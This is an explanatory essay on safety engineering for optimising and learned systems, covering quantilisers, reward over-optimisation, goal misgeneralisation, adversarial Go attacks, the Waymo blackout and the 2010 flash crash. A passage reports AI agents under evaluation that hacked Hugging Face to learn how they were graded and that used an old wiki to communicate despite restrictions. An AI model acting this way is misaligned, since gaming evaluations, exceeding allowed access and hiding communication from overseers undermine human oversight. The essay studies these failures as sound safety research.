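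But the guarantee is only as good as the ordinary behaviour it is based on. Suppose 1% of a newspaper's usual headlines are false, and the false ones get the most clicks. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 that ranks headlines by clicks will choose only false ones. Quantilisers protect people from harms that are rare in ordinary behaviour but do little about common ones. They also need a record of ordinary behaviour, which may not exist for tasks nobody has done before.

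MIRI says that quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a disaster might require three steps in a row, each of which an ordinary agent takes once in 1,000 times. The ordinary agent would then cause the disaster once in a billion times. Quantilising with *q* = 0.01 can make a single step up to 100 times as likely. An agent that quantilises every step could therefore take each step one time in ten and cause the disaster once in 1,000 times, which is a million times as often as the ordinary agent.

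Applying *Quantilizers* to whole plans would restore the factor of a hundred, but would require a distribution over such plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the idea to problems with many successive decisions, under an assumption about how costs at different times relate. It gives an efficient algorithm and concludes that quantilising such problems is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

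An agent could also get around a limit on its effort by building a second agent that has no such limit. Taylor's design discourages this if handing a decision to a powerful maximiser would be bizarre. That protection would weaken if people routinely gave such decisions to powerful programs, because doing so would then be ordinary behaviour.

The evidence for quantilisers is mathematical. Testing the guarantee would be slow, because a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in 10,000.

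### How much pressure is safe?

Marklund and colleagues also study restrained optimisation, in the same paper in which they prove that a competent agent with a poor proxy can do great harm. Their restrained agent maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − *D*

where *D* is the KL divergence from its starting behaviour and λ is the optimisation pressure. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best policies available to somebody who knows nothing about its surroundings or the designer's wishes. Its expected true reward at that point is the contemporary value.

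According to Theorem 3, called "Goldilocks' Law", however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy within that limit, and some pressure above zero, with which the agent beats the contemporary value. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes. It also requires that the starting policies have some chance of differing in true value, since otherwise choosing among them would achieve nothing.

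The proof looks at what happens when the pressure is very slight. The agent multiplies the starting probability of each policy by e^(λ · proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Marklund and colleagues use a proxy equal to the true reward times a small number η, plus random noise that has nothing to do with the true reward. As λ rises from zero, the true value at first increases at the rate

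η · (average variance of true value among the starting policies).

The noise drops out because it favours good and bad policies equally. What remains is positive, so a little pressure must help.

The proof doesn't establish how far the improvement continues. In an invented example, an agent initially chooses good plans 49.95% of the time, useless plans equally often, and harmful plans once in 1,000 times. Good plans have a true value of 1, useless plans 0 and harmful plans −1. The proxy scores the good and useless plans correctly but gives harmful ones a 3.

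| Pressure λ | Good plans | Harmful plans | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 79% | 3% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 54% | 43% | 1.84 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2% | 98% | 2.96 | −0.96 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table, so a designer who watches only that score gets no warning. The right place to stop depends on how common the harmful plans were at the start. If they had been a thousand times rarer, a pressure of 3 would have given a true value of 0.95 instead of 0.10. A designer who knew enough about the harmful plans to find the best λ could forbid them instead.

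The theorem is also weaker than its name suggests, because it guarantees only that *some* proxy works. A developer's own proxy may overrate things of low value, such as exaggerated headlines, and then even slight optimisation pressure can do harm. The gain can also be tiny, because a designer who can communicate very little needs a very small η, and the initial rate of improvement shrinks as η does.

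The usual restraints on optimisation, a penalty for change and early stopping, also limit how much value a model can produce. Marklund and colleagues describe reducing the risk without limiting that value as an open problem.

### Limits on trained language models

Developers already use a method very like a quantiliser, called best-of-*N* sampling. A language model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can only be picked if it is among the *N*, so no answer becomes more than *N* times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes best-of-*N* as a strong baseline and offers a mathematical explanation of why it performs well.

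The same paper proves that the reward a model earns after training moves further from the ideal as the penalty for change weakens and the reward model's errors grow. It also shows how to calculate, before training, how much a given penalty will let a reward score rise. This helps a developer plan, but a calculation from proxy scores can predict only the proxy, and the true reward might be falling under the penalty the developer chooses.

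Other researchers try to adjust the scores for uncertainty. A reward model may be accurate for typical answers and wrong about strange ones, so best-of-N may pick a strange answer because its score is too high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores. This resembles Smith and Winkler's advice to discount noisy estimates more heavily than reliable ones. The method was tested on mathematics and reasoning questions with right answers, so the results don't show how well it would work on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

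Averaging several reward models is another precaution, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that it reduces the exploitation of their errors. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the error spread of a single model. But if all four overrate the same bad answer, the average will too.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes a less restrictive method than a penalty for change. The language model can move far from its starting behaviour as long as it stays in the region where the reward model's predictions are valid. In experiments, this method avoided over-optimisation better than the alternatives. But according to the paper, most studies of this problem use a second, more powerful reward model in place of people, because human judgements are expensive. The second model is also a proxy, so passing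 such a test doesn't establish that a remedy would satisfy human judges.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are oversensitive, meaning roughly that they give different scores to answers of the same quality. A language model trained on these scores learns to prefer some answers over others that are just as good. The proposed fix is to group the scores into a few levels, so that answers within a level get the same reward. This produced better-behaved models, though the coarser scores can slow learning and so lower the model's peak ability. All the training experiments used one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one training algorithm.

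These results are reasonable evidence that developers can delay the point at which a proxy stops working, with a modest loss of ability. The experiments don't test whether developers can protect against rare disasters, because the models only write answers for a grader and the worst they can do is write a bad one.

### Halts and variety

Even with better objectives and gentler searches, ten sensible electricity firms can still choose the same minute, although a quantiliser would happen to make this less likely. Suppose each firm picks at random from the 30 cheapest minutes of the night instead of always taking the cheapest. The grid fails only if six or more firms start in the same minute, and the chance of that is about one in 130,000. The firms pay slightly more for their power because they don't always get the cheapest minute.

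More deliberate methods add slack between systems or stop them when something goes wrong. Chiodo and Müller propose mandatory mechanisms that automatically slow or shut down a program when its behaviour suddenly changes. They compare these to the rods that drop into a nuclear reactor when the reaction speeds up, and to the safety switches in private homes. Both are automatic because a person would be too slow. If either bookseller's program had paused once its price doubled, the spiral would have ended after three rounds. The only drawback would have been an occasional needless pause while someone checked a genuine price rise.

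The limit is harder to set for a firm that normally trades quickly. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a cut-off at $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital, whose faulty system traded about $29 million a minute. But any firm that trades more than $390 million in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day exceeds that limit on average. A large firm would need a much higher limit, so it would lose more in a malfunction before the limit took effect.

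They also argue that one participant with a working shutoff is enough to stop a collision. This is true of the two booksellers, since freezing one price freezes the other, but not of the ten electricity firms. If one firm holds back, the other nine still raise demand by 1,800 megawatts. The grid can absorb only 1,000, so at least five firms must hold back. Identical shutoffs could also cause a second collision if all ten firms detected the trouble and cut 2,000 megawatts of demand at the same moment.

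Halts have sometimes worked in practice. The best-known example is the brief trading pause during the Flash Crash of 2010, after which prices recovered. Chiodo and Müller's proposals are untested, and they describe their work as an early concept paper.

Using different systems addresses correlated failure more directly. Suppose the best available program for checking documents is wrong 10% of the time and three rivals are each wrong 12% of the time. A majority vote among three copies of the best program is still wrong 10% of the time, because they all make the same errors. A majority vote among the three rivals is wrong only about 4% of the time if their errors are independent.

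But every buyer has a reason to choose the best program, so the group may end up with three copies of it unless somebody chooses for everyone. Variety can also do harm where systems need to follow the same convention. The two language models that Hammond and colleagues trained on different rules for emergency vehicles blocked the road because their rules differed. Engineers therefore want systems to detect errors in different ways but follow the same rules for giving way.

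### Registers and licences

Engineers can't protect a system from other systems they don't know about. Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of important algorithmic systems, describing what each one does, where it operates and who controls it. Registering every program would be impossible, so they suggest thresholds for scale, impact and risk. Most of the work would then fall on large companies, while small ones could consult the register without joining it. Companies would object to revealing trade secrets, but even partial information would be useful. For example, other drivers and developers would benefit from knowing which cars drive themselves, even without knowing how the software works.

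Their case for a partial register is arithmetical. If a fraction *f* of systems joins, the share of pairs in which neither system is on the register is

(1 − *f*)².

Registering 10% of systems therefore cuts the number of fully invisible pairs by 19%, and dealing with 70% of them deals with 91% of collisions.

This calculation assumes that knowing about one system in a pair is enough to make the pair safe. That is sometimes true, as when a small firm can look up a large one and adapt. If preventing a collision requires knowledge of both systems, the share of safe pairs is *f*², which is 49% for a register that covers 70% of systems and 1% for one that covers 10%. Preventing the booksellers' spiral would have required knowledge of both systems, because the danger depended on the product of their two multipliers.

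A register is also most useful for simple programs. Anyone who saw the numbers 0.9983 and 1.270589 could have predicted the spiral by multiplying them. No short description of a neural network would let anyone predict how it will react to another network.

Chiodo and Müller would also license the people or companies that develop and deploy algorithmic systems. Applicants would have to study safe deployment and pass a test, and could lose their licence after causing harm, as dangerous drivers do. Licensing would cover small developers whose programs would never qualify for a register, and Chiodo and Müller think it would cost little enough to use outside high-risk fields too. They offer no evidence that licensed developers cause fewer collisions. Training can teach developers to expect collisions and to install a shutoff, but it can't teach them which other systems their own will meet.

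### Gaps in safeguards and reasons to skip them

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to their argument after this and similar incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they write that these incidents have intensified concerns about AI safety, and that warnings about existential risk have increasingly reached the public, alongside calls to slow AI development.

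They describe their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say many AI safety researchers see the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend, and expect the problem to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Covert reasoning would be a serious problem for halts and monitoring, which work only if the system's behaviour reveals that something is wrong.

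The wiki case is hard for ordinary engineering to deal with because the agents found a way to communicate despite a restriction. Engineers can now block that route, but they can't list every other route beforehand, just as the farmer couldn't list every pest. Firms may also leave out known safeguards, which cost money and take time. A firm that competes on speed has the same reason to skip them as the planner had to cut the spare minutes.

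Legal liability can change that incentive, and so is one way to correct an objective. If the van's owner must pay for cargo that misses the ferry, the planner will include the cargo's 2,000 minutes without a separate instruction. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 billion risks causing $100 billion of damage, liability makes it count only a hundredth of the loss. Mandatory safety standards don't have this weakness, because they apply before an accident, but their writers need to know which safeguards to require.

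## How trained systems behave when conditions are unusual

Researchers disagree about how systems that learn from examples are likely to fail when conditions change, which makes it hard to write safety standards for them. Some expect such a system to pursue the wrong goal competently, while others expect it to become erratic. It might also stop and wait for help, or keep working because its training was broad enough.

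The precautions differ too. Running a system several times and comparing the results catches erratic mistakes, but it won't reveal a wrong goal that every run shares. Stopping helps only where inaction does no harm.

### Why good test results promise so little

A developer usually trains a system by reducing its average error on *n* examples,

(1/*n*) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

where f(x_i) is the system's answer to example x_i and y_i is the right answer. The developer then treats the average error on similar examples as an estimate of the error in use. As Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, point out, a low figure guarantees nothing about future performance unless the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples.

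Suppose a driving program makes a mistake at one junction in 10,000, and junctions with dead traffic lights also make up one in 10,000 of its examples. The program could be wrong at every dead light and right everywhere else. During a blackout that puts out half the city's lights, it would then fail at half of all junctions. A program that handled every dead light correctly and made its rare mistakes elsewhere could have the same average error rate.

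If no situation is more than ρ times as common in use as it was in the examples, the error rate in use can't exceed ρ times the error rate on the examples. The quantiliser's limit on harm follows from the same arithmetic. In the blackout ρ is 5,000, so the limit is 5,000 × 0.0001, or one half. There is no such limit for a situation that never appeared in the examples.

Landgrebe and Smith go much further, arguing that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways no sample can capture, and that machines with general intelligence are therefore impossible. But a system may still do well in situations that its training did not cover, even without a guarantee, and only experiments can show how often it does.

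### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic demonstration of an agent competently pursuing a wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all. During training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

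They call this **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. It differs from the over-optimised rewards discussed earlier because the reward here was exactly right. On every training level, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same 10 points, so the score did not favour the intended goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

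Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent was trying to maximise some reward, and the second is that it was following a routine with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the true reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable, on average, than the second does. They would class an agent that simply got stuck as a failure of capability, which they consider less dangerous because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

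The same pattern appeared in other games. One agent had learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was moved, the agent still went to that corner. Another had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This wasn't obviously a mistake, because nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered.

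In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that ignored the coin and missed it in half of those levels would average 9.9 points instead of 10, and even this small loss pushes training towards agents that seek the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. This is good evidence that behaviour learned from fairly narrow variety in training can carry over to much wider conditions. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which the agent continued to learn in the changed levels without receiving any reward there.

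Varying the goal's position during training worked less well in the maze. Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A developer also has to know what to vary. The coin's position is an obvious choice once someone has watched the agent run past the coin, but a large system may have learned thousands of such coincidences from its training, and nobody has a list of them.

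The experiment shows that a system trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. It gives much less evidence about how often this happens in large modern systems, which are trained on far more varied examples than a small game-playing agent.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned the assumption that a very intelligent machine would pursue any single goal consistently. He wrote that people are the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they are a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour. He later helped test the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models the same task many times to see whether their mistakes were consistent or scattered.

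They used a standard piece of statistics, which splits the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers spread around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance **error-incoherence**. In an invented example, three models each answer a question many times, and the right answer is 100.

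| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Half 90, half 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Half 90, half 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

The difference between the first two rows matters a great deal when many copies of a model are running. Like the document checkers discussed earlier, the copies can outvote a scattered error but not one they all make. The CoinRun agent made a consistent error, heading for the same wrong place again and again.

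Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. Multiple-choice answers have no numerical distance between them, so for these they used a version of the split based on KL divergence:

average error = D(*y*, f̄) + average of D(f̄, *f*).

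Here *y* puts all the probability on the right answer, *f* is the set of probabilities the model gives in one run, and f̄ is a kind of average of *f* over all the runs. For programming, they recorded which software tests each attempt passed and compared that record with a perfect one.

The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer and on tasks where they took more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. The longer half of these attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

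Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance. They suggest that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

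From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would favour some remedies engineers already use, such as averaging. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. In the last row of the table above, averaging five answers would cut the variance from 25 to 5 and leave the bias² at 25. But they note that an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again, as when it has deleted a database.

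### Does the measure capture the danger?

The study met strong criticism, some of which its authors accepted. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that error-incoherence is only a proportion. Contrary to the ordinary meaning of "incoherent", a model with almost no errors counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

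One of the study's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They also revised their blog post to say that the measure doesn't cover how many errors a model makes or how consistent it is when it succeeds.

RobertM also disputed the claims about size, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the relationship between size and incoherence was complicated, but that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent. He called the relationship with length "extremely robust".

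Even the result on length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that many questions have only one or two answers that a short argument can support, but several that a long one can. Longer attempts would then reach a wider range of answers whichever model produced them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the range of plausible arguments is a property of the question. The correlation would still be real and matter to anyone who uses the model for long tasks, but we would learn little from it about how models work.

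The interpretation of bias is also disputed. A small network that consistently misses the bottom of the valley may lack the ability to get there. RobertM argues that its falling bias is therefore no evidence about whether a very capable system would have the right goal. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of such systems better than thought experiments do. Such trends have worked well for overall error, but critics doubt that they also work for its two parts, bias and variance.

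Variance isn't always a sign of confusion, either. One commenter on the post pointed out that in many games the best strategy is to act unpredictably. A good poker player sometimes bluffs and sometimes folds with the same hand, and a measure that compares outcomes across games could count this as incoherence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

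A more basic limitation is that the study didn't test unusual conditions. The tasks were mostly standard benchmarks, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals set in training fitted these tasks well. They say that bias might dominate where the training objective is poor. Their results are therefore compatible with CoinRun, where the conditions changed and the error was consistent. The models also date from 2025, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept up a complicated effort long enough to succeed.

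### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The board game Go provides the best evidence that a system can be extremely strong in ordinary conditions and extremely weak in others. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", and with 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best professionals.

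Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network for its response to any position. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and this defence worked in all 1,000 test games.

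The researchers trained a new attacker against the protected program, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the protected program when that program used 4,096 search visits per move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

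The attacker isn't a good Go player, and human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

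KataGo had learned a way of judging whether stones were safe that worked in almost every position but failed badly when the stones formed a ring. This failure doesn't fit neatly into either category. KataGo was optimising to win, as its developers intended, and it wasn't erratic, because it made the same kind of mistake in game after game.

KataGo also estimated that it had a high chance of winning while it was making the mistake, which is a problem for safeguards that rely on a system to ask for help when it is unsure. If it had called a human referee whenever that estimate fell below 90%, the call would have come too late in many of these games.

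### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. At first, 0.08% of its practice games began from these positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against the improved versions, then tried two defences of their own.

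One defence was nine rounds of training. In each round, the researchers trained the defender to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new defender. The other defence was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo's network examines the board in small neighbouring patches, and some people suspected that this made it hard to recognise a large ring.

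| Go program | Visits per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

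Wang and colleagues measured the first two rates, and Tseng and colleagues measured the rest. The rows don't strictly rank the defences, because each program faced a different attacker and the amount of search varied, but no defence came close to removing the weakness. Since the transformer also lost to rings, KataGo's network architecture can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring strange positions.

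Training on rings also left the system open to other attacks. One attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones needlessly, which proved disastrous later in the game.

The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker won 81% of games against the program that survived the nine rounds when that program used 512 visits, but 4% when it used 4,096. In the arms race run by Tseng and colleagues, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against known ones, so they think a Go program might become fully secure if it trained against enough different attacks. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a network that combines both designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handled a set of ring positions better than a conventional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

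An opposing optimiser found these positions. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had noticed the weakness before. Suppose such a position arises by chance in one ordinary game in a million. A tester who watches 10,000 ordinary games then has a 99% chance of never seeing it, while a trained attacker can produce it in nearly every game. KataGo's record against the attacker is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in positions that are unusual by accident. For a system that people try to defeat, such as a fraud filter, the attacker's success rate is more relevant than the rate of accidental failures.

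### Robotaxis in a blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, gives its account of what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. During a major power failure, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. But a car sometimes asks for human confirmation before it proceeds, and with so many lights out, a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo eventually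 suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The cars' learned driving skill seems to have carried over fairly well. The failure came from a rule that people had added. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it was first deploying its cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The blackout isn't an example of goal misgeneralisation, because the rule was an operating choice and not a goal that the software had learned. The cars weren't behaving erratically either, since a car that waited for an answer was doing what its operators intended.

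This makes it an interaction failure. One car waiting at a junction is a minor nuisance and its request for help is answered quickly, but when hundreds of cars follow the same rule in the same blackout, they compete for the same remote staff. A commentary from Stanford CIS (the law school's Center for Internet and Society) notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the remote-help system treats each car as a separate problem.

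### How a queue gets out of control

Suppose a company's staff can answer 300 requests a minute, and its cars send 30 a minute on an ordinary day. Every request gets an immediate reply, and the company may seem to have far too many staff. In a blackout the cars send 600 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 300 every minute.

| Minutes into the blackout | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
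|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 1,500 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 3,000 | 10 minutes |

If demand returns to 30 requests a minute after ten minutes, the staff reduce the backlog by 270 requests a minute and clear it in about another 11 minutes. There is hardly any queue until demand passes 300 requests a minute, after which the queue keeps growing. The delay networks described earlier have the same kind of threshold, and a test with a small outage gives little warning of it. A blackout half as large would produce 300 requests a minute, which the staff could just about handle.

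The table overstates how much the backlog grows, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. Suppose the 600 requests a minute come from 3,000 moving cars that each ask once every five minutes. As cars stop to wait, fewer requests arrive, and the backlog levels off when 1,500 cars, half the fleet, are standing still in the road. The other 1,500 send 300 requests a minute, which is exactly what the staff can answer.

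The company could hire more people, but like the spare minutes in the van's timetable, they would be idle on most days. Having the cars send fewer requests would cost less. If each moving car sent one every 15 minutes, the fleet would send 200 a minute and no lasting queue would form. Waymo is taking this approach by giving its cars information about local power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. But each request the cars no longer send was a chance for a person to catch a mistake. Whether the change makes the streets safer depends on how often those checks prevented accidents, and Waymo gives no figures for this.

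Stopping is usually safe for a single car when its software can't determine what to do. Marklund and colleagues' untrained robot was harmless when it lay on the floor, but a stationary car can block a junction or an ambulance. The company's engineers could therefore make the cars pull over, where there is room, before they request help, so that a slow reply delays only the passenger.

Waymo, an interested party, blames the gridlock mainly on the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. This is plausible, since the city had told people to stay at home and police were directing traffic by hand. But Waymo doesn't say how many of its cars stopped or for how long, so nobody can work out its share of the congestion from its account. The account describes delays and mentions no collisions. Waymo also points to more than 100 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel and to what it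 calls a record of improving road safety. A good record over that distance would be strong evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about a city-wide blackout, because almost none of those miles were driven in one.

### What would settle the dispute

Nobody has yet combined the strengths of these experiments. Langosco and colleagues changed the conditions but used small game-playing agents, while Hägele and colleagues studied large language models but left the conditions mostly alone. A better test would change the surroundings of current AI agents in ways chosen in advance and run each agent many times in every new situation. The same wrong outcome in most runs would count against the hot-mess view, while scattered outcomes would count against the view that trained systems competently pursue wrong goals.

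A consistent error could still come from a lack of ability, as it did with KataGo's rings. To check for this, the researchers could tell the agent exactly what result they want and run it again in the same situation. If it succeeds, it had the ability all along and was probably pursuing something else. Otherwise, it probably can't do the task.

Some of the changes should be real accidents, such as power cuts, in roughly the proportions in which they happen, and a trained opponent should find the others. Developers could then see how much of the danger comes from bad luck and how much from deliberate attacks, which they can't learn from the Go experiments.

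The most useful evidence about robotaxis would be a public log of every long stop, with its location, its cause, how long the car waited for an answer and whether it blocked anyone. A count of stops would not be enough, because one car that stops outside a fire station for half an hour could lead to someone's death, while a hundred cars that each pause for ten seconds are only a nuisance.

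## Whether more capable parts make a safer whole

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars coped well enough with junctions where the traffic lights were out, but together they asked for more help than their shared staff could give. More capable cars that asked for less help would have eased that problem. It is harder to say whether more capable traders would calm a market or disturb it, because each trader's orders change the prices that the others react to.

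### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered quickly and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. It starts with a group of mutual funds that decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

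The group sold through a program set to target an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule seems cautious because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

| New York time | The E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
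| 2:45:28 | With the price down more than 5% since 2:41, the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling, with the price already rising |

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they don't want to hold contracts for long. The regulators' staff described them passing the same contracts back and forth like a "hot potato". FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these traders accounted for about 49% of the volume in those 15 seconds. About half of what the selling program would sell in response was therefore due to trades by firms that kept almost none of the contracts they bought. The program treated volume as a sign of demand when it mostly showed that nobody wanted to keep the contracts.

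Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares.

### Rival explanations and the five-second pause

The sales figures support the official account that the selling program caused the crash, provided that everyone else would have behaved the same without it. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, according to the passage of the official report that Mother Jones (2010) reprinted. Over the same minutes, all the investors who meant to reduce their holdings, including the program's owner, sold more than 80,000 contracts, and those who meant to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. Without the program, sales would have been about 45,000, which the buyers could have absorbed.

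CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, told the Senate that its markets had functioned properly that day. About 1.6 million E-mini contracts were traded in the hour around the crash, of which the program's 35,000 were only about 2%. But the exchange had an interest in that conclusion, and total volume is a poor basis for comparison when so many of the trades were traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

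The high-frequency traders are unlikely to have started the crash. Sixteen of their accounts traded more than 1.4 million contracts that day, but their net holdings fluctuated around zero. Traders who hold so little can't create a lasting excess of 30,000 contracts for sale, but they can't absorb one either. Their trading also made the program sell faster.

In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, the practice Manheim described of placing large orders while planning to cancel them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. His orders may have discouraged buyers that afternoon, but they need not have been the main cause of the crash, because the program's sales were real.

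During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but couldn't complete a trade. It began exactly when the contract hit its lowest price of the day (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011), and the SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause. The timing suggests that the pause may have helped prices recover, but a mechanism that operates only when prices are plunging will often coincide with a low point, and this was a single case.

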